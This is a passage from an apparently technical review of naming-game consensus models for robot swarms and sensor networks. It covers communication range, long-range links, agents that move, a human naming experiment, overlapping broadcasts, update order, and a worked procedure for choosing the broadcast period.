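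- A neighbour becomes undecided too. This happens if the undecided agent sends a neighbour the word it lacks. The probability is 1/(2N).

The border is therefore three times as likely to close up as to widen. In the long run, it contains no undecided agents 59% of the time, one 34% of the time, two 6% of the time and three about 1% of the time. Direct simulation gave almost identical figures. Under the hearer-only rule, the undecided agent drops a word only when it hears one, so by the same count the border is twice as likely to close up as to widen. Borders should then be a little wider but still narrow.

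The undecided agent is equally likely to keep A or B, so the border moves left or right at random. Its typical displacement after t exchanges is about √(0.44t/N) places, so moving ten places takes about 230N exchanges. A cluster disappears when the borders on either side of it meet. As the surviving clusters get larger, their borders have further to move before meeting, so each merger takes longer.

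On a plane, borders also tend to straighten. An agent at the tip of a bulge has more neighbours outside its cluster than inside, so it tends to switch, and small clusters shrink for the same reason. This effect is weak along long, nearly straight borders. Agreement takes about N² exchanges in total on a square grid and about N³ on a line, compared with N^1.5 in a well-mixed group.

Local contact keeps memory use low. Few agents are undecided at any time, so the peak number of words per agent does not grow with the size of the group. Dall'Asta and colleagues found the same trade-off between memory and speed on random networks. Raising the average degree from 4 to 16 sped up convergence but increased peak memory. When they kept the number of links the same but arranged more of them in triangles, so that more of an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, memory use fell and convergence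 took longer. Links based on range produce many such triangles, since two agents close to a third are usually close to each other.

### A few long-range links

Lu and colleagues also tried adding links between randomly chosen agents, however far apart. In hardware, these could be directional antennas on a few sensors or fixed relay routes through the network. With an average of p such links per agent, the number of broadcasts each agent needed before the group converged grew as N^0.31 and fell as p^−0.79. Making the group ten times larger then roughly doubles the number of broadcasts per agent, compared with a more than twelvefold increase without the links. Doubling the number of links cuts the number of broadcasts per agent by about 42%.

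At first, clusters grow slightly more slowly than they would without the links, because borders between clusters tend to stick near the ends of the links. The links start to help when the typical cluster is about as wide as the distance between linked agents, which is proportional to 1/√p. From then on, most clusters are linked directly to distant ones, and the group behaves much like a well-mixed one. The group therefore needs more than a handful of links. With 1,000 agents, p = 0.001 would add a single link and make almost no difference, while p = 0.05 would add 50. According to *Agreement dynamics on small-world networks*, the number of words each agent needs to store should stay bounded even with the links.

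The placement of links also affects how quickly agents agree. Dall'Asta and colleagues simulated 100 communities with only single links between them. Within each community, every agent could talk to every other. Each community settled on its own word, and about 100 words then coexisted for a period that was longer in larger systems. An agent linked to another community hears its own community's word from all its other neighbours and a foreign word from just one, so it drops the foreign word before spreading it far. Maity, Manoj and Mukherjee (2012), in *Opinion formation in time-varying social networks*, found that strong communities also kept several words in use indefinitely in contact networks recorded from day to day. A designer whose agents gather in such groups needs many links between the groups, spread over different members.

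### Agents that move

Movement can spread words over long distances, as long-range links do, because agents carry their words with them. A static group can never agree if its network is split into separate pieces, but moving agents keep meeting new partners and will eventually agree at any range.

In *Consensus in networks of mobile communicating agents*, Baronchelli and Díaz-Guilera (2012) simulated 100 agents in a 200-by-200-unit square with opposite edges joined. In each time step, every agent moved a distance v in a straight line and then picked a new direction at random. One agent also broadcast a word in each step under the hearer-only rule, so convergence time is the total number of broadcasts by the whole group. The average degree reaches 1 at a range of about 11 units and 4.5 at about 24.

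Whether such a group forms clusters depends on a race between agreeing and drifting apart. An agent that keeps changing direction covers a distance proportional to the square root of time, so the time it takes to leave a local group of n agents is proportional to n/v². The time that group needs to agree is roughly constant, because in a dense group everyone hears each broadcast and a sparse group has few members. Dividing the first time by the second gives

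η ∝ n/v²

where n itself increases with range. If η is large, neighbours agree before they part. If it is far below 1, they part first. Baronchelli and Díaz-Guilera use the ratio to separate extreme cases, and it is too rough to predict exactly where one gives way to the other.

With a short range and fast movement, η is small and no lasting clusters form, so the agents behave like a well-mixed group and converge on a word together. When the average degree is below 1, convergence is slow mainly because many broadcasts reach nobody. Convergence time is therefore proportional to 1/d², so doubling the range d cuts it to a quarter. Memory use is highest here, because each agent meets carriers of many different words, and it falls steadily as the range increases.

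When agents move slowly and their range is below the connection threshold, isolated groups each agree on their own word, and wandering agents then have to carry the words between groups. Convergence time falls as 1/v², where v is the agents' speed, so doubling the speed cuts it to a quarter. A modest increase in range has less effect. Memory use is low because most agents hold a single word. It is lowest at a range of about 11 units and rises again at shorter ranges, where agents within range of one another form thin chains in which more words can coexist.

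Well above the connection threshold, the agents behave like the static network of Lu and colleagues, and convergence time falls as d^−5.2. Speed makes little difference, and none at a range of about 80 units or more, where the first broadcast reaches at least half the group. For slow agents, memory use peaks at a range of 50 to 60 units, when each agent hears 20 to 28 others. At that range, an agent hears many competing words, but no broadcast reaches enough of the group to produce agreement. Memory use falls at longer ranges, and once everyone can hear everyone, the whole group immediately adopts the first word spoken.

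Adding agents to the same square had little effect on these totals. For slow agents, the number of broadcasts the whole group needed fell at first and then levelled off. For fast agents, it grew more slowly than N^0.05. If the total stays the same while the number of agents doubles, each agent needs to make only half as many broadcasts on average. Memory per agent also levelled off.

Designers need to take care when applying this model's speeds to hardware. One agent broadcasts per step, so an agent takes about 100 steps between its own broadcasts and drifts about 10v in that time. The effect of speed depends on how this drift compares with the range, so a robot that is fast in centimetres per second may still count as slow if it broadcasts often. An agent also spreads faster if it turns less often. If it moves in a straight line for a time τ before each turn, its rate of spreading is proportional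 to v²τ, so doubling τ doubles the rate and doubling the speed quadruples it.

The simulations in *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network*, where agents could broadcast concurrently, followed a similar pattern. With more than 143 agents in the 1 m arena and frequent broadcasts, movement hardly affected convergence time. With 32 to 143 agents, movement mattered more than how often the agents broadcast, and with fewer than 32, both mattered. Real robots gain less from movement because they bump into one another.

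An agent's movement should not depend on whether it has settled on a single word, even if stopping settled agents would save power. Lipowska and Lipowski (2021), in *Evolution toward linguistic coherence in naming game with migrating agents*, tested this on a grid. When all agents could move, clusters kept growing, even with only 1% of the grid occupied. When only agents with several words could move, the group usually froze into islands, each with its own word, separated by empty space. With 80% of the grid occupied, even a movement probability of one in 10,000 per step appeared to push the group towards this outcome. One word spread to most of the group only when the agents with several words spent almost all their steps moving. Baronchelli and Díaz-Guilera suggest the opposite policy, in which agents move apart after a success to avoid forming local clusters, but they did not test it.

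### An experiment with people

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but Centola and Baronchelli (2015, *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*) tested the effect of contact patterns in groups of people. They recruited volunteers online and showed everyone in a group the same picture of a face. In each round, the software paired participants at random with one of their permitted partners, and both typed a name for the face within 20 seconds. A match earned each of them $0.50, and a mismatch cost each $0.25. Participants then saw what their partner had typed, but they were not told the size of the group or what anyone else had chosen, and they earned nothing for agreement across the group.

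The groups differed in who could meet whom. On a ring, each person's partners were the four nearest people. On a random network, each person also had four partners, but from anywhere in the group. In a fully mixed group, anyone could meet anyone. Groups had 24 or 48 people, except for one fully mixed group of 96. The 13 trials involved 480 people and lasted an average of 25 to 40 rounds, with each person playing about once per round.

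| Contact pattern | Trials | Average share using the leading name |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, four partners | 4 | 30% |
| Random network, four partners | 3 | 33% |
| Fully mixed | 6 | 96% |

Under the two patterns with four partners, no name ever reached more than 45% of a group. In the groups of 24, people on the ring matched more often at first than people in fully mixed groups, and some ring groups matched half the time as early as round 4. But after 25 rounds, the ring groups still matched less than 75% of the time. In the fully mixed groups, one name had reached more than 60% of people by round 12, and everyone came to use it between rounds 20 and 22. The group of 96 took a similar time to agree.

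The contact pattern is the likely cause, because it was the only planned difference. In a survey afterwards, people's guesses about the size of their group and the number of partners they had met did not differ significantly between arrangements. The choice of names did not seem to drive the result either, since two trials with a fixed list of ten names, shown to each person in a different order, gave the same pattern. People behaved much like the model's agents, with 95% of their choices fitting the rules of the naming game.

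The experiment was too short to show that people with four partners would stay divided. In Centola and Baronchelli's simulations of groups of 48, fully mixed groups agreed within the length of the experiment, random networks took about 180 rounds, and rings took more than 1,000. The experiment therefore shows that contact patterns determine whether a group has one convention or several by a given deadline. It also shows that distance alone does not cause the split. People on the random network had partners from all over the group, but they still reached local agreement first because they kept meeting the same four people.

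Later work supports the direction of the effect. In *Online network topology shapes personal narratives and hashtag generation* (2024), people in fully mixed groups converged on a dominant hashtag more easily than people with fixed neighbours, although the difference was small. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) studies the same question in networks of language models.

### Choosing range and density

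The results suggest the following order of work, with trial runs in which an observer can read every agent's list.

1. Measure the range of the weakest agents and use it as d. If ranges vary, have agents ignore signals from further away, so that hearing is mutual.
2. Calculate k = πNd²/L², and lower it if the arena has walls. The loss is about 8% when the range is a tenth of the arena's width and 18% when it is 22%.
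3. If the agents stay put, aim for k of at least ln N + 4.6, and more in a walled arena. For 50 agents in a 1 m square, this means k = 8.5 and a range of about 23 cm. A range of 17 cm would only just reach the connection threshold, and 10 cm would give k = 1.6.
4. If the agents move, a lower k will do, but below 4.5 expect the time to depend on how far they travel between broadcasts. If k is below 1, increase the range or the number of agents before anything else.
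5. Time a small group at the planned density, then scale up. For static agents, multiply the broadcasts per agent by the increase in group size to the power 1.1, and leave a wide margin for slow runs.
6. If the result is too slow, increase the range until interference cancels the gain. After that, add random long-range links, or let the agents move faster or turn less often.
7. Record the peak number of words held by any one agent at the final setting. A change that speeds up agreement can increase it.

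A poor choice usually shows up in trial runs well before the deadline:

| What the observer sees | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents hold no word, or only one they invented, long after the rest have begun to agree | Isolated agents, often near walls or corners | More range, or movement |
| Most exchanges succeed early, but several words remain, each in its own area | Slow borders between clusters | More range, or random long-range links |
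| The number of different words stops falling and matches the number of dense groups | Too few links between communities | More links, spread over different members |
| Every agent holds one word, neighbours agree, and nobody moves, but the group is divided | Agents stop moving once they agree locally | Movement that does not depend on the word list |
| Lists keep growing and few exchanges succeed | Agents part before they can agree | More range, or slower movement if memory is short |
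| More range no longer shortens the run | Interference, or k already close to N | A return to the shorter range |

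## Letting exchanges overlap

Most of the figures so far come from simulations in which one agent speaks at a time. Nothing enforces that order among robots and networked programs, so their exchanges are concurrent, meaning they overlap in time. An agent may then choose a word before it has processed what its neighbours are saying.

An agent may also receive several words at once, and the order in which it handles them can then affect which words it keeps. Suppose an agent holds only *tavo* and receives both *tavo* and *miru*. If it handles *miru* first, it adds *miru*, then deletes it when it handles *tavo*. If it handles *tavo* first, it ends up with both words.

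### One loop for every agent

The agents in *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* all run the same short loop, once every 0.1 seconds. Leaving out the lines that move the agent, each pass works like this:

1. Add one to a step counter.
2. Collect the words that have arrived since the last pass and shuffle them.
3. Apply the hearer-only rule to each word in turn.
4. If the counter is a multiple of n, pick a word from the inventory, or invent one if the inventory is empty, and broadcast it.

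The broadcast period is therefore 0.1n seconds, so n = 10 gives one broadcast a second. Shuffling simulates the unpredictable order in which messages reach real robots. Without it, a neighbour whose word always came last in the list would have more influence than the others.

An agent listens before it speaks, so its choice takes account of every word it has received. Neighbours speak without having heard each other only when they speak in the same step. To reproduce this, a simulator has to hold each broadcast until the next step. If it delivers words immediately, agents processed late in a step will hear those processed earlier, and some exchanges will no longer overlap.

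### Two agents that speak at once

Two agents are enough to show the problems overlap can cause. Agent P holds only the name A, and agent Q holds only the name B. Both follow the hearer-only rule, and every message arrives. The numbers below are derived from the rule, not taken from a published study.

Until they agree, the two agents are always in one of three states:

| State | If one agent, picked at random, speaks | If both speak at once |
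|---|---|---|
| Split: one holds A, the other B | Mixed | Undecided |
| Mixed: one holds a single word, the other both | Agreement (1/2), mixed (1/4), undecided (1/4) | Does not arise from a split |
| Undecided: each holds both | Mixed | Agreement (1/2), split (1/2) |

When one agent speaks in the mixed state, half the time it is the agent with a single word, and the other agent then keeps only that word. Otherwise the agent with both words speaks. If it sends the shared word, nothing changes, because only hearers delete words. If it sends the other word, both agents are then undecided.

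Let S, M and U be the average number of broadcasts still needed from the split, mixed and undecided states. When the agents speak one at a time,

S = 1 + M

M = 1 + M/4 + U/4

U = 1 + M

Substituting the third equation into the second gives M = 2.5, so S = 3.5 broadcasts.

When both speak at once, it is easier to count rounds of two broadcasts each:

S = 1 + U

U = 1 + S/2

This gives S = 4 rounds, or 8 broadcasts. The extra broadcasts come from swapping. If two undecided agents send different words, each keeps the word it hears and deletes the one it sent, so they are as divided as they were at the start.

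Suppose each agent broadcasts once a second. If their broadcasts are half a second apart, agreement takes 3.5 broadcasts on average and never more than four, so it is done within about two seconds. If they broadcast together, it takes four rounds on average and there is no upper limit. The chance of still disagreeing halves every two rounds, so about 3% of pairs are still split after ten. (A lost message can break the pattern, because then only one of the agents changes.)

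Overlap also increases memory use here. Agents that speak at the same time always reach a peak of four words in total. When the speaker is chosen at random, the peak is four words in a third of runs and three in the rest.

### How much overlap to expect

In a larger group, the expected number of neighbours that speak in the same step as a given agent is roughly

overlap = average degree × step length / broadcast period

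This assumes that agents start at random points in their broadcast cycles. In the 1 m arena, 300 agents with a 10 cm range have an average degree of 9.4. If the agents are scattered at random, the chance that at least one neighbour speaks in the same step is 1 − e^(−overlap).

| Broadcast period | Starting points | Neighbours speaking in the same step | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Random | 0.94 | 61% |
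| 10 s | Random | 0.094 | 9% |
| Any | All the same | 9.4 | Over 99% |

The last row matters because the paper does not give the counters' starting values, and if they are all the same, the published loop makes every agent speak in the same step. A longer period would not prevent this. Every agent would also invent a word before hearing one, producing 300 different words, compared with about 29 if the starting values were scattered. One step later, the average agent would hold about ten words.

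The published results fit scattered starts better. The paper reports generally low memory requirements and attributes a rise in memory at very short broadcast periods to more agents speaking simultaneously. If the agents had all started together, they would all have spoken at once whatever the period. A reimplementation should still set the counters explicitly, giving each agent a random starting value between 0 and n − 1.

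Even when agents start at random times, two agents with the same fixed period that speak in the same step once will do so every time. At a period of 1 second, about one in ten pairs of neighbours stays locked together this way until the agents move apart. Adding a small random amount to each waiting time breaks up these pairs. Physical kilobots already have some random variation in their timing because they wait for a random time when the infrared channel is busy.

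The estimate also depends on the step length, which can be an artefact of the simulation. A kilobot handles each message as soon as it arrives, and its clock ticks about 32 times a second. With a step of 1/32 of a second, the overlap at a period of 1 second falls from 0.94 to 0.29.

The same problem arises in other fields. *Biased versus unbiased numerical methods for stochastic simulations* (2023) points out that updating agents in fixed steps allows simultaneous changes that a continuous-time process rules out. For models of contagion, *The limitations of discrete-time approaches to continuous-time contagion dynamics* (2016) shows that short steps reproduce continuous-time dynamics accurately, but that this accuracy breaks down as the steps get longer. A designer can check the step length by halving it while keeping the broadcast period the same. If convergence time or memory use changes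 noticeably, the step is too long.

### Splitting an exchange into events

The loop avoids replies by using the hearer-only rule. Perumalla (2017), in *Concurrent Conversation Modeling and Parallel Simulation of the Naming Game*, kept the ordinary rule, with one hearer per exchange, and divided each exchange into three events that happen at different times:

1. Speak. The agent picks a word and a hearer, records the word as "in progress" and sends it.
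2. Hear. After a transmission delay, the hearer adds the word or deletes its others, as usual, and sends back a success or a failure.
3. Revise. After a second delay, the reply reaches the speaker, which deletes its other words if the exchange succeeded. It then clears its record of the word in progress and waits for a random time before speaking again.

An agent has only one exchange of its own in progress at a time, but other agents can send it words while it waits for the reply. Suppose P holds *tavo* and *miru* and sends *tavo* to Q. Before Q's reply arrives, R sends *miru* to P. P already holds *miru*, so the exchange with R succeeds and P deletes *tavo*, the word it has just proposed to Q.

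Perumalla considers either accepting the deletion or restoring the word in progress after any such deletion. The published algorithm restores the word, so P holds both *miru* and *tavo* until Q's reply arrives. P then keeps both words if the reply is a failure, or only *tavo* if it is a success.

This protects the word, but P and R can still disagree. R keeps only *miru* because it has been told that *miru* succeeded, while P may be about to delete *miru*. The record matters most after a failure, because a success reply would restore *tavo* even if P had deleted it.

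Replies do not fix the problem in the two-agent example either. Under the ordinary rule, P and Q need 2.25 exchanges on average if one of them, picked at random, speaks each time. If they always speak at the same time and follow Perumalla's algorithm, they need four rounds, or eight exchanges. When undecided agents send different words, each now ends up with the word it sent instead of the one it heard, so they still disagree. Perumalla's random waits make it unlikely that two agents will keep speaking at the same time for long.

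The amount of overlap depends on how the message delay compares with the wait between exchanges. If each message takes a time d and an agent waits an average time T between exchanges, it spends a fraction 2d/(2d + T) of its time expecting a reply. In a well-mixed group, where each agent hears about as often as it speaks, this fraction is also the average number of words that reach an agent during one of its own exchanges. That is about one word for every six exchanges when d is a tenth of T, and two for every three when d equals T.

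*Naming Game on Networks* handles conflicting successes differently. Everyone in a group speaks, and the model then selects which words to transmit and in what order, favouring those that more members spoke or could hear directly. Once an agent succeeds with a word, it keeps that word for the rest of the group's exchange. In simulations of 1,000 agents, agreement was faster when each group was allowed more words, so speaking together need not slow agreement if the group's members handle the words in a common order. Independent agents would need a way to establish that order, which adds the kind of coordination the naming game is meant to avoid.

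### What delay does to a run

Perumalla compared the event-based version with the sequential game for 1,024 agents, averaging ten runs for each case. The average inventory was smaller when exchanges overlapped. Agreement took more exchanges as the delay grew, but with short delays it took about as long as in the sequential game. The text gives no numbers for these differences.

Other measures of memory responded differently. The peak number of different words in the group was below the sequential figure when delays were short and closer to it when they were long. The largest inventory held by any one agent was closest to the sequential figure when delays were short.

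Perumalla attributes the smaller average inventory to faster mixing, since many exchanges can spread matching words at the same time. That would explain a difference over time, but the comparison is by number of exchanges. Running more exchanges per second would not by itself change how many words agents hold after a given number of exchanges, so the cause of the reduction remains unclear.

Overlap does not seem to change how convergence time grows with group size. Perumalla ran the model with up to 262,144 agents and estimated that N agents took roughly 3N^1.5 exchanges to agree, the same exponent as in the sequential game. These larger runs were possible because separate events can run on separate processors. In the best case, this cut the simulation time from 4,800 seconds to 1,400.

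Soni and colleagues extended the model to allow several hearers per exchange. The speaker deleted its other words only if every hearer already held the word sent. Each of 1,000 agents started with a different word. When any agent could speak to any other, going from one hearer to ten reduced the number of exchanges from about 100,000 to 11,000. When agents could speak only to those within a fixed distance, the number fell from about 400,000 to 13,000.

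However, a word sent to ten hearers is received ten times. In the first case, hearers therefore processed about 110,000 words instead of 100,000, so using more hearers saved transmissions and time but not processing. In the second case, the number of words processed also fell, from 400,000 to about 130,000. The peak number of words across the group was higher with more hearers. These runs vary the number of hearers but not the amount of overlap, so they cannot show how much overlap contributed.

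### Changing how many agents update at once

*Self-Organization of Vocabularies under Different Interaction Orders* (Vera, 2017) isolates the effect of update order by keeping the rule fixed and varying how many agents apply it in each step. The agents sit on a square grid with opposite edges joined, so each has four neighbours, and every agent starts with a different word.

Under this rule, unlike in the naming game, an updating agent hears one word from every neighbour. If any of the words are new to it, it adds them all and deletes nothing. If it knows them all, it keeps only the one that comes first in a fixed ranking, and it sends that word from then on. Only the hearer changes, as in the hearer-only rule, but the choice of word is never random and the ranking favours some words over others.

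| Scheme | Agents that update in a step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One, in a fixed order | Agreement |
| Fully asynchronous | One, picked at random | Agreement |
| α-asynchronous, α = 0.1 or 0.5 | Each with probability α | Agreement, much as when one random agent updates at a time |
| α-asynchronous, α = 0.9 | Each with probability 0.9 | Agreement, after oscillations that die out |
| Synchronous | All | Two words that alternate forever |

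With one agent updating at a time, groups of 65,536 agreed after about 300 updates per agent in either order. Of the other schemes, which used 4,096 agents, only the synchronous one failed to reach agreement, and it failed from all 100 starting arrangements. The total number of words swung between one and two per agent, and two different words remained.

The stall is the two-agent swap on a larger scale. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every black square has only white neighbours. In one step, all the agents add their neighbours' words. In the next, each agent keeps the highest-ranked word its neighbours sent, ignoring its own. Words that start on black squares therefore move to white squares and back, while words that start on white squares move the opposite way, so the two sets never compete. One word wins in each set, and the winners change places every two steps.

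Vera, Montealegre and Goles (2015) had already studied the same rule in *Automata networks for multi-party communication in the Naming Game*. They proved that synchronous updating on any connected network ends either in agreement or in a cycle of two states, and that updating one agent at a time always ends in agreement. In their simulations, the cycle began at about 150 steps, compared with about 50 in Vera's later paper. Fifty steps seems too early for only two words to remain, because a word advances one square every two steps and may have to travel 64 squares on this 64-by-64 grid, which takes 128 steps.

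A similar split occurs in models where agents hold rankings instead of words. According to *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026), updating all agents at once can sustain oscillations on networks that divide into two such halves, while updating them one at a time typically lets the group settle.

A real swarm is unlikely to meet the conditions for the permanent stall. The stall requires a network that can be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ, which is possible on the grid because its sides are an even number of squares long. If the network contains a loop with an odd number of agents, such as three agents that can all hear one another, the two sets of words mix and the highest-ranked word wins. Networks based on range contain many such triangles. In the naming game, agents with two words also choose between them at random, so a pair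 that always speaks at the same time will eventually agree.

The finding that a little irregularity is enough for agreement does carry over. With α = 0.9, the group agrees even though nine in ten agents still update together. This is another reason to vary the waiting times in the time-step loop.

Synchronised rounds remain common in simulations. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) use them for communities of language-model agents. They warn that synchronised rounds can produce oscillations, although they found similar results with asynchronous updates.

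### Whether overlap saves memory or uses more

Perumalla's runs suggest that overlap reduces memory use. *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* reports the opposite at very short broadcast periods, where memory rises again after falling as the period gets shorter. The two results do not contradict each other, because the studies changed and measured different things:

| | Perumalla | *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* |
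|---|---|---|
| Rule | Ordinary, with a reply | Hearer-only |
| Hearers per exchange | One | Everyone within range |
| Network | Fixed contacts | Changes as agents move |
| What varied | Sequential or overlapping exchanges, and the delay | Broadcast period |
| Memory measure | Average inventory over the course of a run | Peak number of words per agent, on average |

The difference in measures alone could explain the conflict. An average over the agents at each point in a run can fall even if a few agents briefly need more memory, or if the peak is higher but shorter. The number of hearers also matters. Baronchelli found that broadcasting needs more memory on networks than pairwise exchange, even without overlap. Simultaneous broadcasts can also give one hearer several new words in a single step, while each speaker in Perumalla's scheme adds at most one word to one inventory.

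Neither study isolates the effect of overlap. Changing the broadcast period also changes how far agents travel between broadcasts and how many different words they encounter. Perumalla's delays affect both how many exchanges are in progress and when agents revise their inventories.

Vera's simulations come closer because they change the update order but keep the same rule and grid shape. The total peaked at about three words per agent when randomly chosen agents updated one at a time, and at about five when agents updated one at a time in a fixed order. Synchronous updating must also reach five in its first step, since every agent then adds four new words to its own.

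The fixed order has no overlap, so overlap cannot be the whole explanation. In both high-memory cases, every agent hears all its neighbours once before any agent gets a second turn. In a random order, some agents have a second turn and delete words before others have had their first. This suggests that regular timing can increase the peak even when only one agent updates at a time.

The multi-robot paper lists measuring how likely exchanges are to overlap as future work. A direct test would run the loop at one broadcast period with the same agents and movements, first with random starting counters and then with identical ones. In a third run, the agents would take turns in a random order, with the same number of broadcasts per second. Recording the average inventory, the peak across the group and the largest inventory of any one agent would show which of these measures change with overlap.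 Until someone runs that comparison, a designer should size each device's memory from the largest inventory seen in trials with realistic timing, because a single agent can run out of space even when the average is low.

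## Choosing how often to broadcast

The broadcast period is one number in each agent's program, so it is easier to change than the radio's range or the arena's size. Agents usually agree sooner with a shorter period, but they send more messages. The size of this trade-off depends on how far the agents move between broadcasts.

### Three intervals called latency

Engineers may use "latency" to mean the broadcast period, the transmission delay or the turning interval (the time an agent moves in a straight line before it picks a new direction).

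A longer broadcast period means fewer messages per second. A longer turning interval makes agents spread out faster, which can speed up agreement. A longer transmission delay means that agents act on older information, and in Perumalla's model it increased the number of exchanges needed. Reducing "latency" by making agents turn more often can therefore slow agreement.

*Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* uses the word for the first two intervals and varies both in its simulations. It does not vary the transmission delay. In its trials with physical robots, the broadcast period and the turning interval were always equal, so those trials cannot separate their effects.

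### Which interval matters at each density

The simulated agents were points that moved at 1 cm/s in a 1 m square and never collided. An agent that left on one side came back on the opposite side, so there were no walls. Groups had 10 to 500 agents, each with a range of 10 cm, and both intervals ran from 10 to 50 seconds. Density determined which interval had more influence on convergence time:

| Agents | Average degree | Interval that matters most |
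|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 32 | Below 1 | Both |
| 32 to 143 | 1 to 4.5 | Turning interval |
| More than 143 | Above 4.5 | Broadcast period, if it is short |

With 10 agents, about three in four broadcasts go unheard. Two agents that pass each other without turning stay within range for about 12 seconds on average, because the mean path through a circle of radius 10 cm is 15.7 cm and their mean relative speed is 1.27 cm/s. An agent that broadcasts every 10 seconds therefore does so about 1.2 times per meeting, while one that broadcasts every 50 seconds does so in only about one meeting in four. Shortening the period means fewer meetings pass without a broadcast. Agents also meet new partners more often if they turn less often.

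With 32 to 143 agents, convergence took nearly the same time at different broadcast periods, because most of the run depends on agents carrying words between groups that have already agreed. A designer can therefore lengthen the period from 10 seconds to 50 and send up to four-fifths fewer messages with little increase in convergence time. However, memory use rose with both intervals in this range.

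With more than 143 agents, the agents no longer have to carry words, and how often they turned made almost no difference when they broadcast every 10 seconds. When they broadcast every 50 seconds, it mattered again, and agents that turned less often agreed sooner.

### The square-root relation

The paper examined the broadcast period more closely with 300 agents. It varied the period from 1 to 500 seconds and found that convergence time grew roughly as the square root of the period. If p is the period in seconds, T the convergence time in seconds and B the number of broadcasts per agent, then

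T ≈ c√p

B = T/p ≈ c/√p

where c depends on the group, the arena and the movement. A period four times as long doubles the convergence time and halves the number of broadcasts per agent:

| Period multiplied by | Convergence time multiplied by | Broadcasts per agent multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the two equations gives T × B ≈ c², which does not contain the period. Changing the period can therefore trade time for messages, but it cannot reduce both.

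The exponent is approximate because the paper's line with a slope of 0.5 is a "guide for the eye", not a fit to the data. Convergence times also oscillated around the line, and at some periods a longer turning interval shortened the run.

### Why fewer messages can be enough

Static agents, like those of Lu and colleagues, need about the same number of broadcasts to agree on a name however long they wait between them. Quadrupling the broadcast period therefore quadruples the convergence time without reducing the number of messages.

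Moving agents save messages by waiting longer between broadcasts, because each broadcast then reaches different neighbours. An agent that broadcasts every second has moved only 1 cm since its last broadcast, so it mostly repeats itself to the same neighbours. One that broadcasts every 50 seconds has typically moved 22 to 50 cm, depending on how often it turns, and nearly all its hearers are new. It also carries its word into areas where other words are in use. Baronchelli and Díaz-Guilera likewise found that, for the same average degree, convergence time grows more slowly with group size when agents move than when they stay still.

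*Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* instead takes the small effect of the turning interval as a sign that the 300 agents behaved much like static ones. But static agents would have given an exponent of 1, not 0.5, so movement must have mattered unless something else made short periods wasteful. The turning interval more likely had little effect because even the agents that turned most often travelled 10 cm first, which is their full communication range. By then they had left most of their neighbours behind.

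As the period rises from 1 second to about 10, broadcasts overlap less, which may explain part of the saving. Beyond about 10 seconds, overlap is too rare to make much difference.

Sarwate and Dimakis (2008), in *The Impact of Mobility on Gossip Algorithms*, found that movement also helps in a different problem, in which agents each hold a number and find the group's average by repeatedly averaging with a neighbour. For n agents fixed on a grid, the number of messages needed grows as n². If a constant fraction of them can move anywhere between messages, it grows only as n. But when all the agents move along parallel lines, the improvement is at most a constant factor, because information still has to pass from line to line. These results assume that agents have time to mix between messages. In simulations without that time, movement helped less.

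### Fewer messages, later agreement

*Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* compares the reduction in broadcasts to the "slower is faster" effect. Gershenson and Helbing (2015), in *When slower is faster*, use that name for systems that perform worse when their parts try to do better. People who rush for a narrow exit, for example, block it and get out later than a calm crowd would. The comparison works only if we count messages, because the 300 agents took more seconds to agree as the period increased, apart from the oscillations.

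In the voter model, slowing agents down can save time. Stark, Tessone and Schweitzer (2007), in *Decelerating microdynamics can accelerate macrodynamics in the voter model*, gave agents an inertia that made them less likely to change their opinion. Giving every agent the same fixed inertia only delayed agreement, and halving the rate of change doubled the time. But when an agent's inertia grew the longer it kept an opinion, moderate growth brought agreement sooner than no inertia. This kind of inertia amplifies a small lead because it holds supporters of the leading opinion in place. A longer broadcast period, by contrast, slows every agent equally and favours no word.

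A real radio or infrared channel could still produce the effect when time is measured in seconds, because agents that broadcast too often can overload the channel. Gershenson and Helbing list overload as one of the conditions for the effect. The simulations delivered every message, so overload could not occur in them.

Studies that favour less communication may also have a different goal. Talamali, Saha and Marshall (2021) found in *When less is more* that robots with a shorter communication range adapted better when the best option in their surroundings changed. The naming game has no best option to track, and range is a separate setting from the broadcast period.

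### How the period affects memory

In the simulations, the peak number of words per agent, averaged over the group, stayed between about two and five. With 300 agents, this peak was high at long broadcast periods, lower at intermediate ones, and higher again at very short ones.

The values are high at long periods because an agent wanders through several groups that have not yet settled on a word and collects a different one from each. The longer gap between broadcasts also delays the success that clears its list. The number of invented words does not explain the high values, because with scattered starting times it should be about 30 whatever the period.

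At intermediate periods, neighbours exchange words several times before they drift apart. They form clusters quickly, which keeps most inventories short.

When the broadcast period is very short, more broadcasts overlap, so different words cross between neighbours. Overlap is inversely proportional to the period, so this increase should occur only at periods of a few seconds or less, and at even shorter periods on hardware that handles messages faster.

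### A procedure for choosing the period

The following procedure is for moving agents above the connection threshold. It starts from a set of trial runs at one period, p₀.

1. Record the convergence time of a slow run, such as the slowest in 20, as T₀. Divide it by p₀ to get the broadcasts per agent, B₀. Record the largest inventory of any agent as well.
2. For a time limit T_max, keep the period at or below p₀ × (T_max/T₀)².
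3. For a limit of B_max broadcasts per agent, keep the period at or above p₀ × (B₀/B_max)².
4. If the second value is above the first, no period meets both limits. Increase the range, the density or the speed of the agents instead.
5. Run a second set of trials at the chosen period to check the time, the messages and the largest inventory. There is no formula for memory, so if it is too high, try periods on either side.

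Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 agents with a period of 10 seconds take 200 seconds to agree in a slow run, or 20 broadcasts each. The designer can allow at most six minutes and 12 broadcasts per agent. The time limit requires a period of at most 10 × (360/200)² = 32 seconds, and the message limit requires at least 10 × (20/12)² = 28 seconds. A period of 30 seconds meets both limits, with an expected 346 seconds and 11.5 broadcasts per agent. With a time limit of five minutes, no period would meet both limits, because the longest allowed would be 22.5 seconds and the message limit would still require at least 28.

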